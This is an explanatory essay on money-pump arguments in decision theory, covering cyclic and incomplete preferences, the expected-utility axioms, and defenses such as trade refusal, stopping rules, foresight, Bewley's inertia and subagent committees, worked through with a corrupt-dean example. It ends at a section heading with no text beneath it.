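# Trade refusal, status quo bias and other simple defenses against money pumps

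## Cyclic preferences, incomparable options and the money pump

In decision theory, a money pump is a series of trades that an agent finds individually acceptable but that leave it with less of something it values than it could have kept for free. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that certain patterns of preference are irrational, on the grounds that they would lead an otherwise sensible agent to pay for what it already had. The most familiar target is a cycle, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent that cannot rank some pairs of options is vulnerable to a subtler version. A natural reply is that the agent could simply decline the trades. How good that reply is depends on which trades the agent declines and what else it turns down.

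*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) illustrates the cycle with a new professor in 1955 and a corrupt dean. The dean has three contracts: A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor starts with A. C pays much more, so the professor gives the dean $20 to swap A for C. B has more prestige than C and pays only slightly less, so the professor gives the dean another $20 for B. For the same reason, the professor then gives the dean a third $20 to swap B for A. The professor now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer C again.

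The story goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. In their example, Mr. S. has cyclic preferences over three jobs and pays a cynical department head $25 for each switch. They also object to his preferences on grounds that don't depend on these payments. On their account, a rational choice picks an option to which the chooser prefers no other available option. Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, because whichever job he takes, he prefers one of the other two.

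His reasons are understandable, though. He weighs rank against salary, and for him an extra $500 doesn't make up for a drop of one rank, but an extra $1,000 makes up for a drop of two. A simple-looking rule can also produce cycles. Suppose someone ranks options on three criteria and prefers one option to another when it ranks higher on at least two. If the rankings from best to worst are A, B, C on the first criterion, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

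### Preference, indifference and gaps

The formal definitions start from a single relation, X ≿ Y, which means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. X and Y can be certain outcomes or lotteries over outcomes.

- The agent **prefers** X to Y (X ≻ Y) if it ranks X at least as high as Y but does not rank Y at least as high as X.
- It is **indifferent** (X ∼ Y) if it ranks each at least as high as the other.
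- It has a **preferential gap** (X ∥ Y) if it ranks neither at least as high as the other.

Indifference and a gap look alike in a single choice, since an agent with either may take X or Y. They differ in that a small improvement to one option turns indifference into a preference but leaves a gap in place. The professor will be indifferent between two copies of contract A that differ only in the colour of the ink, but will take whichever copy has a dollar added to the salary. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, someone must choose between caring for their mother and fighting for their country. If they cannot rank these options, an extra dollar for either one would hardly settle the choice, even though they prefer staying with the dollar to staying without it.

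In Gustafsson's terms, a sweetening of A, written A+, is certain to be better than A in one respect the agent cares about and is otherwise just like A. A souring, written A−, is certain to be worse in one such respect and is otherwise the same. The professor who leaves the dean's office with contract A and $60 less has a souring of A.

If adding a dollar to X does not make the agent prefer the result, X+, to Y, the usual inference is that the agent was never indifferent between X and Y. This assumes that someone who prefers X+ to X, and is indifferent between X and Y, ought to prefer X+ to Y. An agent whose preferences and indifferences do not chain in this way could compare every pair of options and still not prefer X+ to Y. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact rationality conditions under which tests of this kind reveal incomplete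 preferences, and conclude that the tests need not show any problem for rational choice. The distinction between incomplete preferences and indifference that does not chain matters less for money pumps because, as Gustafsson points out, an "indifference" that survives a souring exposes an agent to the same kind of scheme as a gap in preferences does.

An agent who has not thought about how two options compare does not necessarily have a gap between them. Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. He compares this to a pocket calculator, which does not store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum when someone asks. An agent has a gap only if, on comparing the options, they would rank neither at least as high as the other.

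Gaps in an agent's preferences allow a two-step pump. Suppose an agent has an apple and cannot rank an orange against either the apple or the apple minus a penny. An exploiter offers the orange for the apple, then offers the apple back for a penny. The agent's preferences permit both swaps, and accepting both leaves it with the apple and a penny less. But its preferences don't require either swap. If the agent stops at the orange, it has not ended up with something it likes less than the apple, and the exploiter has made no money. The dean's pump is stronger, at least against a professor who judges each offer by itself, because that professor prefers every swap. A pump in which the agent's preferences require each step is called a forcing money pump. Simple habits of refusal therefore protect more easily against pumps that exploit gaps than against those that exploit cycles, although Gustafsson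 constructs a forcing pump for gaps using further assumptions about caution.

### The four axioms

Cyclic preferences and preference gaps each violate an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard formal account of rational preference. Four axioms are enough to yield the theory for lotteries with finitely many outcomes.

**Completeness** requires the agent to rank at least one of any two options at least as high as the other. The agent can be indifferent between two options, but it can't treat them as incomparable.

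**Transitivity** requires that an agent who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. The axiom excludes cycles of strict preferences, but also some other patterns. For example, a coffee drinker who likes sweeter coffee might be unable to taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but able to taste the difference between one and three. If only taste matters, this person is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. These preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences.

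**Independence** means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a lottery that gives X with some probability, and otherwise Z, to a lottery that gives Y with the same probability, and otherwise Z. Many people find this harder to follow than it sounds. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second pair is the same as the first pair preceded by a die roll. On a one or a two the person gets nothing, and on any other number they get the original option. Adding the same risk of getting nothing to both options has reversed the person's preference, which violates independence.

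**Continuity** requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers some lottery between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other lottery between X and Z. This means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. A person violates continuity if they prefer two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would accept no risk of death for the second bar.

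An agent that satisfies all four is an expected-utility maximizer. There is some way of assigning a number u(o) to each final outcome o such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

Σ u(o) · p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) · p_Y(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o under X. The die-roll example shows how this bites. Set the utility of getting nothing at zero. The first preference then requires u($1 million) to be more than half of u($3 million), and the second requires it to be less than half. No assignment of numbers does both.

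The axioms restrict the structure of preferences but not their content. A professor who cared only about prestige or only about salary could satisfy all four. Gustafsson argues for the first three with money pumps and for continuity with something close to a money pump. It is disputed whether avoiding losses commits an agent to the axioms.

### Four ways of meeting a series of offers

Preferences alone do not determine what the professor does in the dean's office. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general difficulty that each choice in a series can seem perfectly suited to a person's concerns while the series as a whole serves them badly. The outcome depends on how the person connects one choice with the next.

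Theorists draw the situation as a decision tree, with a square for each choice, a branch for each option, and the agent's final holding at the end of each path. To keep the tree small, we can assume the dean charges only for the last swap. At the first of the three squares, the professor can keep A or take C. At the second, he can keep C or take B, and at the third, he can keep B or pay to get A back. The possible endings are A, C, B and A−.

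The tree relies on two assumptions. The first is that a professor who strictly prefers one option to another would always pay at least a tiny amount to have it. Otherwise, the professor could escape the pump by never being willing to pay for anything. The second is that preferences stay fixed. In *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) state explicitly that the professor still prefers B to C after exchanging A for C.

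*Myopic choice* means treating each offer as if it were the last. The myopic professor prefers what is on offer at every square, so accepts three times and ends with A−.

A *naive* chooser considers all the plans now available and starts on one with an acceptable ending, without asking whether the plan will survive later temptation. Cyclic preferences make it hard to say which endings are acceptable, since every ending is worse than some other. One workable rule discards an ending only if some other ending beats it and also beats everything that it beats. That rule discards A−, because A beats both A− and B, the only ending that A− beats. So the naive professor may set out for B. Once the professor reaches B, keeping A for free is no longer possible. Only B and A− remain, and the professor prefers A−, so the professor pays after all.

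In *sophisticated choice*, an agent predicts their later choices and works backwards from them, a method called backward induction. A sophisticated professor foresees that taking B would lead to A−, and prefers C to A−, so the professor swaps A for C and then stops trading. This defeats the dean's original scheme, but Rabinowicz found in 1997 that a modified pump works even against agents with foresight.

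*Resolute choice* means adopting a plan and carrying it out even when one would choose differently without it. The resolute professor decides at the door to leave with A and does so, despite preferring C when the dean offers it.

### Sure losses and missed gains

Any rule for resisting a money pump should prevent a sure loss and should not pass up a sure gain.

A sure loss occurs when the agent knowingly ends up with a souring of something it could have kept by refusing every offer. The test supposes that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, because a professor who loses money to a dean with private information may only be ill-informed. The loss can be of any size and need not be in money, since someone who does not care about money loses nothing, in this sense, by giving it away.

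A missed gain is an outcome that the agent prefers and could have reached through some series of trades, but passed up because of its rule. For example, a professor who never swaps contracts cannot lose $60 to the dean. But if the dean offers to raise the salary on the full professorship from $5,000 to $5,500 in exchange for the old contract, the professor must refuse and so misses $500 a year. A professor who accepts every swap that looks like an improvement gets the $500, but is again vulnerable to the money pump when the cycle of offers begins.

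The second test needs care when an agent has cyclic preferences. If Mr. S. can get any of the three contracts, he will prefer one of the others to whichever he ends up with, so missing that gain cannot count against one rule more than another. A missed gain clearly counts against a rule when the agent could have had a sweetening, meaning what it holds and a little more.

Gustafsson concludes that exploitability is a sign of irrationality but that forgoing a sure benefit, by itself, is not. He imagines a trader who offers a little more money at every step of an endless series, but anyone who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a penalty. Wherever the agent stops, one more step would have brought more money, so even a person with ordinary preferences cannot avoid forgoing a sure benefit. The example depends on the series having no end. Where the dean has only a few contracts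 to offer, an agent that turns down the free $500 cannot be defended this way, and it loses as much as if it had paid a $500 bribe.

The tests also leave open whether the preferences themselves are rational. A professor could escape the dean by ceasing to prefer C to A, but in Gustafsson's view that would concede the argument, since the professor had to give up the cycle to be safe. He also considers the likelihood of meeting such a dean irrelevant, because whether a person is rational should not depend on luck. Likelihood does matter a great deal to the practical value of a defense, since a habit of refusing swaps protects against corrupt deans but costs money when deans are generous.

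People often favor what they already have, and researchers distinguish two forms of this. Status quo bias is a tendency to choose an option because it is the current state or the default. The endowment effect is a tendency to value a good more once one owns it, so people often ask more to sell a good than they would pay to buy it.

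## Noticing the cycle, and looking ahead before the first trade

The crudest defense is to refuse every offer. Nobody can pump an agent that follows this rule, because the agent always keeps what it started with. It doesn't need to remember past trades, predict future offers, or even know its own preferences. But it gives up every gain that trade could bring, including the free $500 raise. Most replies to the money pump are therefore attempts to find a rule that refuses only the trades that belong to a pump.

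### Stopping when the cycle shows

The philosopher Frederic Schick gave the best-known reply in 1986. He argued that a victim who works out what is going on can trade for a while and then decline to pay for any more deals. *Money Pump with Foresight* (Rabinowicz, 2000) quotes him as saying that such a person "need not act as if he wore blinders" and that "seeing what is in store for him, he may well reject the offer."

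To test this, we need to specify which offers the professor declines. A natural rule is to refuse any swap that would leave him with something worse than he held earlier, but "worse" is ambiguous. It could mean narrowly that the new holding is a souring of an earlier one, such as the same contract with less money, or broadly that he would rather have the earlier one back.

Under the narrow rule, the professor pays $20 to swap A for C and another $20 to swap C for B, since he has held neither C nor B before. He refuses the third offer because it would return him to A with $60 gone, which is a souring of the contract he started with. He is left with B and $40 less. This isn't a sure loss in the strict sense, because he could not have had B by refusing every offer. It is still a poor result by his own preferences, since he has paid $40 to move from A to B and prefers A.

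The broad rule stops him one offer sooner. When the dean proposes B, the professor remembers that he held A and that he prefers A to B, so he stays with C. He has spent $20 and has something he prefers to what he came with. The rule never blocks a swap for someone with transitive preferences who only makes swaps he prefers, because each swap improves on his last holding and therefore on every earlier one. Anyone who follows the rule and remembers everything he has held can't end up with a souring of his original holding.

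The longer the cycle, the more money someone can lose before noticing it. Rabinowicz describes someone who compares a hundred options on a hundred criteria and prefers whichever of two options wins on more of them. With suitable rankings, each option beats the one before it on ninety-nine criteria, and the first also beats the last on ninety-nine. At $20 a swap, someone following the narrow rule pays $1,980 before the first option comes round again. If we leave the payments out of the comparison, someone following the broad rule starts refusing about halfway round, after paying roughly $1,000.

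Both rules also depend on a good record of past holdings. Suppose the professor remembers only the contract in his hand and the one before it. When the dean offers A for the third $20, he remembers B and C but not A, so the narrow rule allows the trade and the cycle begins again. The broad rule still works with three contracts, because he remembers A when the dean offers B. It fails in the cycle of a hundred, where each option is clearly preferred to the one two steps before it.

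The dean can get around the narrow rule even if the professor's memory is perfect. If the professor matches contracts by title, the dean can rename the full professorship. If the professor compares the terms instead, the dean can add a slightly nicer office. A full professorship with a nicer office and $60 less is not strictly a souring of the original, because it is better in one respect, but the professor may well like it less. The broad rule would catch this, because it depends on which contract he prefers and doesn't require the two to match.

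If the professor has learned only to stop dealing with this dean, an associate dean can still make the third offer and collect the third $20. Keeping a record of his own holdings would protect the professor from both deans.

### Working backward from the last offer

Someone who notices the cycle only after trading has begun may already have paid, but someone who knows the whole series of trades in advance can plan for it. In the standard pump, as Gustafsson presents it, only the last swap carries a fee. A sophisticated professor reasons backward from that swap. He takes C for free and stops there, because he foresees that if he took B, he would then swap it for A−, which is A minus the fee.

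Rabinowicz checks the version with a fee for every swap. If the professor prefers having C after paying one fee to having A after paying three, he makes one swap and stops, as before. If he has the opposite preference, he can predict that one swap would lead him through the whole cycle, so he refuses the first swap and keeps A. The result holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, because a chooser who looks ahead correctly knows where the first trade will lead and makes it only if he prefers that outcome to what he has.

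### A dean who repeats his offers

The reply from foresight works because a refusal ends the trading, an assumption Dougherty identifies in *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014). Rabinowicz's modified pump removes this assumption. The dean now makes exactly three offers whatever happens, and if the professor refuses one, the dean repeats it at the next stage. Each offer depends only on what the professor currently holds. The dean offers C in exchange for A, B for C, and A− for B. The table works backward from the last stage.

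| Offer and current holding | Ending if he accepts | Ending if he refuses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third offer, holding B | A− | B | Accept |
| Third offer, holding C | B | C | Accept |
| Third offer, holding A | C | A | Accept |
| Second offer, holding C | A− | B | Accept |
| Second offer, holding A | B | C | Accept |
| First offer, holding A | A− | B | Accept |

The professor accepts all three offers and pays for the contract he already had, although he foresaw this outcome. Refusing once no longer lets him keep his holding. He would only finish one step earlier in the cycle, and he always prefers the next step. Rabinowicz proves by the same reasoning that a persistent trader can run the pump for any number of rounds, as long as the fees never outweigh the preferences.

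In this case, remembering past holdings works better than predicting future offers. A professor who follows the broad stopping rule would take C, turn down B twice because he once held A, and end up with C without paying anything.

The backward reasoning also has a weak point, because it requires the professor to predict what he would do after refusing the first offer, even though refusing would be a mistake by the same reasoning. It is unclear why he should trust himself to choose well after a mistake. Gustafsson shows how this doubt can block the pump. Suppose the professor expects that if he accepted C, he would then blunder by refusing everything else and end with C. If he refuses the first offer, he expects to trade sensibly and end with B. He prefers B to C, so he refuses the first offer and pays nothing. His expectations are consistent, because accepting would then have been irrational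 and he predicts blunders only after an irrational move.

Rabinowicz answers this kind of worry by saying that, in a short series, a person firmly committed to backward reasoning could treat a past lapse as an isolated mistake. Dougherty objects that this answer doesn't work for people with less confidence in themselves, and that two lapses in a row start to look like a disposition. He also says Rabinowicz is wrong to claim that only the final choice is reached through an earlier mistake. The passage he quotes is about the standard pump, where the claim is true, but Dougherty is right that it fails for the repeated offers.

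His own pump doesn't require backward reasoning. Jones has a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, however much of each she has. A seller offers her strawberry for her vanilla and a small payment, then chocolate for strawberry, then vanilla for chocolate. Accepting each offer gets her a flavor she prefers to the one she gives up, whatever she does about the other two. So she accepts all three, and ends with the same three pints and less money.

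This does not require Jones to trust her future rationality, but it works only for goods that come in interchangeable units, which excludes professorships. It also requires that one choice not influence the next. If refusing the first offer would cause Jones to refuse the others, she is really choosing between making all the trades and making none, and she should make none. Dougherty acknowledges both limits.

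### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz devised the Upfront Money Pump to avoid these difficulties. The dean reverses the order of the offers, and now the first acceptance ends the trading. The professor holds A throughout unless he accepts something. The dean first invites him to pay a small fee and keep A. If the professor declines, the dean offers B for A, and if he declines that too, C for A. Once more the professor starts from the end:

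- At the third offer he would swap A for C, because he prefers C.
- At the second offer, refusing B would therefore leave him with C. He prefers B, so he would accept it.
- At the first offer, refusing to pay would therefore leave him with B. He prefers A−, so he pays.

Because he looks ahead, he pays the dean for a contract he already had and gets nothing in return. A myopic professor would refuse to pay for what he has, refuse B because he prefers A, and then take C for free. The broad stopping rule gives the same good result.

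In this pump, every move that backward reasoning recommends ends the trading, so the professor never has to trust himself after a mistake. *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* proves by contradiction that refusing the first offer is irrational. Suppose that refusing it were rational. The professor would then reach the second offer still rational and still trusting his own rationality. If refusing there were rational too, he would expect to take C at the third offer. But he prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer can't be rational, and he would take B. Refusing the first offer would therefore amount to choosing B over A−, contrary to his preferences.

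The loss can be as large as the dean likes. Suppose a one-cent difference never reverses any of the professor's preferences. The dean prepares about a hundred million offers that go round the cycle. The last costs one cent, and each earlier offer costs a cent more than the one after it. The first offer is to keep A for $1,000,000.02. By the same backward reasoning, the professor should accept it.

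A professor who refused every offer would have kept A. Two of his three refusals match his preferences, since he prefers A to both A− and B. Only the last goes against them, because he prefers C to A. If he could count on himself to make that last refusal, declining B would leave him with A, which he prefers, and so would declining to pay. Someone who bound himself to a plan of refusing would be safe for the same reason.

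Gustafsson objects that when the third offer comes, the professor prefers C, all things considered, and that it is irrational to choose against such a preference. The objection relies on a principle he calls Decision-Tree Separability, according to which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. The principle also counts against the broad stopping rule. In the dean's original scheme, that rule makes the professor keep C and refuse B because he once held A, although he prefers B to C and can't get A back by refusing. So both rules protect him by making him act against a preference he still has. That seems a modest drawback if the aim is only to keep his money, but the rules are a weaker defense of the cyclic preferences, because he is safe only when he doesn't act on them.

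One might defend the professor who pays by saying that he never really had the option of keeping A for free, since he could not make his later self refuse C. Gustafsson agrees that paying is reasonable given the professor's preferences, but he faults the preferences themselves, because their cyclic structure prevents the professor from keeping A for free.

Foresight can also make a cyclic agent miss a gain, even when no one is trying to take its money. Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, constructs such a case, which we adapt to the dean's office. The dean offers B for A, then C for B, then A+ for C, where A+ is the full professorship with a small raise, and the first refusal ends the trading. If the professor accepted every offer, he would have his original job and more money. But the raise is small enough that he still prefers C to A+, so he would stop at C.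 Foreseeing this, he would stop at B, because he prefers B to C. Foreseeing that, he keeps A, because he prefers A to B. Under the stopping rule he also refuses B at once. He misses the raise under both rules because he would first have to accept a contract he likes less.

### Ruling out endings one would not choose

In 2017 the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a more selective defense, which he calls self-regulation. The agent first asks which of all the possible endings it would choose if it could simply pick one. It then avoids, if it can, any option that might lead through rational choices to an ending it would not have picked. Nobody would pick A− if A were also available, so in the Upfront Money Pump the self-regulating professor declines to pay and presumably goes on to accept B.

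Gustafsson gives two replies. The first is that the proof by contradiction still applies. If the professor would go on to take B, then declining to pay amounts to choosing B over A−, and he prefers A−. Ahmed answers that even if this makes self-regulating agents irrational, nobody has exploited them. Gustafsson considers that irrelevant, because he is asking whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences. Ahmed's answer is relevant if the question is whether self-regulation protects an agent, which it does against this pump.

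The second reply is a pump that works against self-regulation. The professor holds a lottery ticket that gives him contract A, B or C with equal chances. After the draw, the dean will offer to swap the contract he has won for the one he prefers to it, for two small fees, and the professor knows that he will accept. He will trade A for C, B for A, or C for B, so he will still have an equal chance of ending up with each contract, but he will have paid two fees. Before the draw, the dean offers not to propose the swap if the professor pays a single fee now.

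The professor would not have picked either ending from the full list, because holding the ticket and paying nothing is better than both. Self-regulation requires him to avoid such endings only if he can, and here he can't. He pays one fee because that is better than paying two. Self-regulation therefore doesn't fully protect him, though the dean now has to arrange a lottery and follow it up whatever the result.

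Some other rule may do better. Gustafsson credits Cubitt and Sugden with an idea similar to self-regulation. In *On money pumps* (2001), they formally define invulnerability to money pumps, along with a requirement that the agent be as opportunistic as possible, and show that behavior can meet both conditions while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. This doesn't contradict Gustafsson, because the result is about patterns of behavior, and Gustafsson's agents must also act on their preferences at every choice.

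### A choice without a trader

If the dispute is only about how Mr. S. responds to the dean's offers, one way to settle it is to remove the offers. In 2013 Gustafsson proposed a *synchronic* version of the argument, which takes place at a single moment, with Mr. S. choosing once from all three jobs. He has no trades to refuse and no later choices to foresee, but whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Davidson and his colleagues had made the same criticism of him in 1955.

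Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, replies that this takes too much for granted, because preferences between pairs of options need not determine what someone prefers when all three are available. In an example he borrows from the philosopher John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home instead would seem cowardly. Offered all three, he can happily choose Rome, which seems cultured and not cowardly.

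Levy accepts that Maurice may have no cycle at all, because staying at home out of cowardice is a different option from just staying at home. But he adds that we can't explain every cycle this way, or nobody could ever have cyclic preferences and the ban on them would rule nothing out. So he considers someone who sees no relevant difference between C when the alternative is A and C when the alternative is B, and whose preferences really are cyclic. Even this person may view C differently when both A and B are available, or he could pick at random. Either way, he can choose from the three without being condemned to dissatisfaction.

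Levy's reply succeeds against the synchronic argument but doesn't protect the agent from a persistent dean. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the agent can still choose rationally from the whole set of options, and vicious otherwise. Levy has shown that some cycles are benign. But the dean offers only one swap at a time, and his repeated offers work equally well against an agent with either kind of cycle.

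Levy also quotes the philosopher David Lewis, whose argument suggests that none of these ways of refusing addresses the real problem. Lewis was writing about Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. He granted that there are few "sneaky Dutchmen" about, and that if you see one coming you can refuse to do business with him. In his view, a Dutch book reveals that you hold "two contradictory opinions about the expected value of the very same transaction," which is irrational whether or not anyone takes advantage of it. If the same holds for money pumps, the professor's $60 loss is only a symptom of an inconsistency, and a habit of refusing would prevent the loss without removing the inconsistency.

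It is hard to say what the inconsistency is without relying on the loss. Mr. S. has a reason for each of his three preferences. Rabinowicz argues that exploitability alone does not show that such preferences are irrational, because well-grounded attitudes can be exploitable too. For example, someone with good reason to expect that brainwashing will make him too skeptical of a true claim should not trust his future opinion of it. But a bookmaker who keeps coming back can use that distrust to guarantee him a loss. Rabinowicz admits that the parallel is imperfect, since the cyclic agent doesn't expect his judgment to get worse.

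Rabinowicz also compares the agent to a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. The wife prefers C to A and A to B, and the husband prefers B to C. Neither has cyclic preferences, but a trader can still sell the wife C for A, the husband B for C, and the wife A for B, with a fee each time, even though both know what is happening. He thinks better coordination would be desirable, but that the lack of it doesn't make either spouse irrational. He says the same of a single person who can't control their later choices.

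## Keeping the current holding unless the offer is clearly better

The broad stopping rule protects a professor with cyclic preferences by making him refuse a contract he would rather have. An agent that merely can't rank some of its options can use a less restrictive rule and swap only for something it strictly prefers to what it holds. The agent with the apple therefore refuses the orange, and the exploiter never gets to sell the apple back. The rule still allows clear improvements such as the free $500 raise, so the agent gives up less than it would by refusing every offer.

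Under this rule, an agent that starts with A can end up with A− only through a chain of swaps, each to something it prefers. Since it also prefers A to A−, the chain would form a cycle of preferences. An agent without cyclic preferences therefore can't end up with A−, no matter how many offers it gets or in what order. It doesn't need to remember past trades or predict later ones.

The rule doesn't help the professor in the dean's office, since he strictly prefers every swap. But some apparent cycles may really be cases where the person can't rank the options. The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" is not transitive. Toby Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, proposes instead that rational people may regard some options as incommensurate in value, and that keeping the status quo is a reasonable habit when they do. If Mr.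 S. found on reflection that he couldn't rank the full professorship against the best-paid job, he would keep the professorship when the department head offered that job, so the money pump would never start.

### Inertia when the odds are unknown

The rule entered economics through a theory of uncertainty. The economist Frank Knight had distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. In *Knightian Decision Theory*, Truman Bewley (1986) formalized this distinction by dropping completeness from the standard theory of choice under uncertainty and adding an assumption he called inertia. Under this assumption, there is a status quo, and a person accepts an alternative only if they prefer it to the status quo. The central problem in the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), is to make this assumption precise and defend its rationality.

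*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) describes Bewley's ranking as unanimity among probability distributions. The person has a set of distributions instead of a single one, and ranks one option at least as high as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution in the set.

Suppose a bettor thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 40 and 60 percent, and cares only about expected winnings. A bookmaker offers a bet that pays $10 if it rains and costs $10 if it doesn't. The bet is worth −$2 at 40 percent and +$2 at 60 percent, so the bettor can't rank it against not betting. The opposite bet has the same problem. Under inertia the bettor declines both. The bettor will stake $10 on rain only if the winnings are more than $15, because only then is the bet favorable even at 40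 percent.

Without inertia, the bookmaker could exploit the gap. Suppose the bettor takes the first bet, which their preferences allow. The bookmaker then offers a second bet that pays $9 if it stays dry and costs $11 if it rains. Holding both bets means losing $1 whatever the weather. But the bettor can't rank that loss against holding only the first bet, because the first bet is worth less than −$1 if the chance of rain is 40 percent and more than −$1 if it is 60 percent. So the bettor may accept the second bet too. Inertia prevents this sure loss by keeping the bettor from taking the first bet.

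The rule needs a status quo to fall back on. Gilboa and colleagues compare it to criminal law, where a court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt and otherwise defaults to "not guilty". A civil court has no obvious default and must decide between the parties some other way. Similarly, the rule doesn't help an unemployed person choose between two job offers they can't rank if staying unemployed is worse than either.

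For cases like this, Gilboa and colleagues consider a second rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set of probabilities. It ranks every option, regardless of what the person already has. A bettor who followed it and somehow already held the $10 bet on rain would pay $1 to get rid of it, because a certain loss of $1 is better than the bet's worst valuation of −$2. Inertia is also cautious, but it avoids changes that the person can't justify rather than bad prospects, so under inertia the same person would keep the bet.

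### One set of preferences, two prices

The economist Michael Mandler has used the same idea to explain why people hold on to what they own. Suppose someone is sure that a mug is worth between $3 and $7 to her but can't narrow it down further. She sells the mug only for more than $7 and buys it only for less than $3. An observer sees a selling price more than twice the buying price, which is the usual sign of an endowment effect.

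Behavioral economists usually explain such a gap by assuming that preferences change with ownership. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats the same person with different possessions as different agents. We then can't judge whether a decision made her better or worse off, and many claims about her preferences can't be tested. On his account, her preferences never change, but they are incomplete. Keeping the mug is then consistent with her self-interest, and there is no reason to expect the habit to fade.

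Her choices can still look cyclic. When she has the mug, she won't trade it for $6, and when she has $5, she won't trade it for the mug. She also takes $6 over $5. Someone who inferred her preferences from these choices would conclude that she prefers the mug to $6, $6 to $5, and $5 to the mug. Yet no trader can lead her around this cycle, because two of the three preferences are inferred from refusals to trade. *The Rationality of Choice* (Mandler, 2025) argues more generally that an agent can violate the standard axioms without harm, whether preferences are defined as judgments of welfare, which may be incomplete, or as patterns of choice, which may be intransitive. Keeping the status quo unless something unambiguously better comes along protects the agent in both cases.

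The agent needs this protection only when it can't rank the options. In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade* (2009), Mandler shows that swapping options it can't rank may leave an agent with an inferior outcome, while swapping options it is indifferent between never does.

Mandler's explanation covers reluctance to trade things that are hard to compare. It wouldn't cover an owner who refused to exchange her mug for an identical mug and a dollar, because refusing wouldn't protect her from anything. So if people also turn down clear improvements, something other than incomplete preferences must be causing them to refuse.

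There are ways to act on incomplete preferences other than staying put. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in the journal *Psychological Review*, divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of implementation, or how to act when preferences don't settle the matter. It counts both conservative and "coherently arbitrary" policies as effective forms of implementation. Under a coherently arbitrary policy, the owner of the mug could decide to value it at $5 and stick to that figure, buying below $5 and selling above it. A trader couldn't pump her, and she would make many trades that inertia rules out.

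### A committee in which every member has a veto

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) interprets the rule differently, saying that an agent that keeps its current holding behaves like a committee that trades only by unanimous agreement. The example is an agent choosing among four pizzas. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni.

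One committee member wants pepperoni above all, and the other wants mushroom. These scores reproduce the agent's preferences:

| Pizza | Pepperoni lover's score | Mushroom lover's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 1 |
| Both toppings | 3 | 3 |

The agent prefers one pizza to another exactly when both members score it higher. A swap from mushroom to both toppings raises both scores, so the agent accepts it. A swap from mushroom to pepperoni lowers the second member's score and a swap back lowers the first's, so a member vetoes each swap. If we plot the scores on a graph with one axis for each member, the agent will only move up and to the right. The *order dimension* of a set of preferences is the smallest number of axes that can reproduce it in this way. Here it is two, because a single axis would have to put pepperoni above mushroom, below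 it, or level with it.

Any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options have such a committee. It can be built by listing every complete ranking that agrees with the agent's preferences and giving each ranking to one member. The members then share all the agent's preferences, but some of them disagree about any two options between which it has no preference, and their vetoes keep the agent where it is. The order dimension is usually much smaller than the size of this committee. The bettor, for example, needs only two members, one who puts the chance of rain at 40 percent and one who puts it at 60 percent, because a bet that is favorable at both ends of the range is favorable everywhere in between.

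### The same refusal in two series of offers

Vetoes protect an agent in one kind of series of offers but leave it worse off in another. Suppose the agent holds A and can't rank B against A, A− or A+. In both series below, the second offer comes only if the agent accepts the first.

| Offers | An agent that swaps freely across gaps | An agent that stays put |
|---|---|---|
| B for A, then A− for B | May end with A− | Keeps A |
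| B for A, then A+ for B | May end with A+ | Keeps A and misses A+ |

In the first series, the single-souring pump, keeping the current holding is safe. In the second, the single-sweetening case, the agent misses A+ because it would first have to trade A for B, which is not a clear improvement on A. Even if someone gave it B, it would refuse A+, because A+ isn't a clear improvement on B.

Missing a sweetening counts against the rule. But the first offer is the same in both series, so an agent that looks only at its holding and the current offer cannot yet tell whether B leads to a loss or a gain. It could do well in both by ranking B between A and A+, though this would close the gap. It would then accept B for A, accept A+ for B, and refuse A− for B.

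### A contract to waive the vetoes

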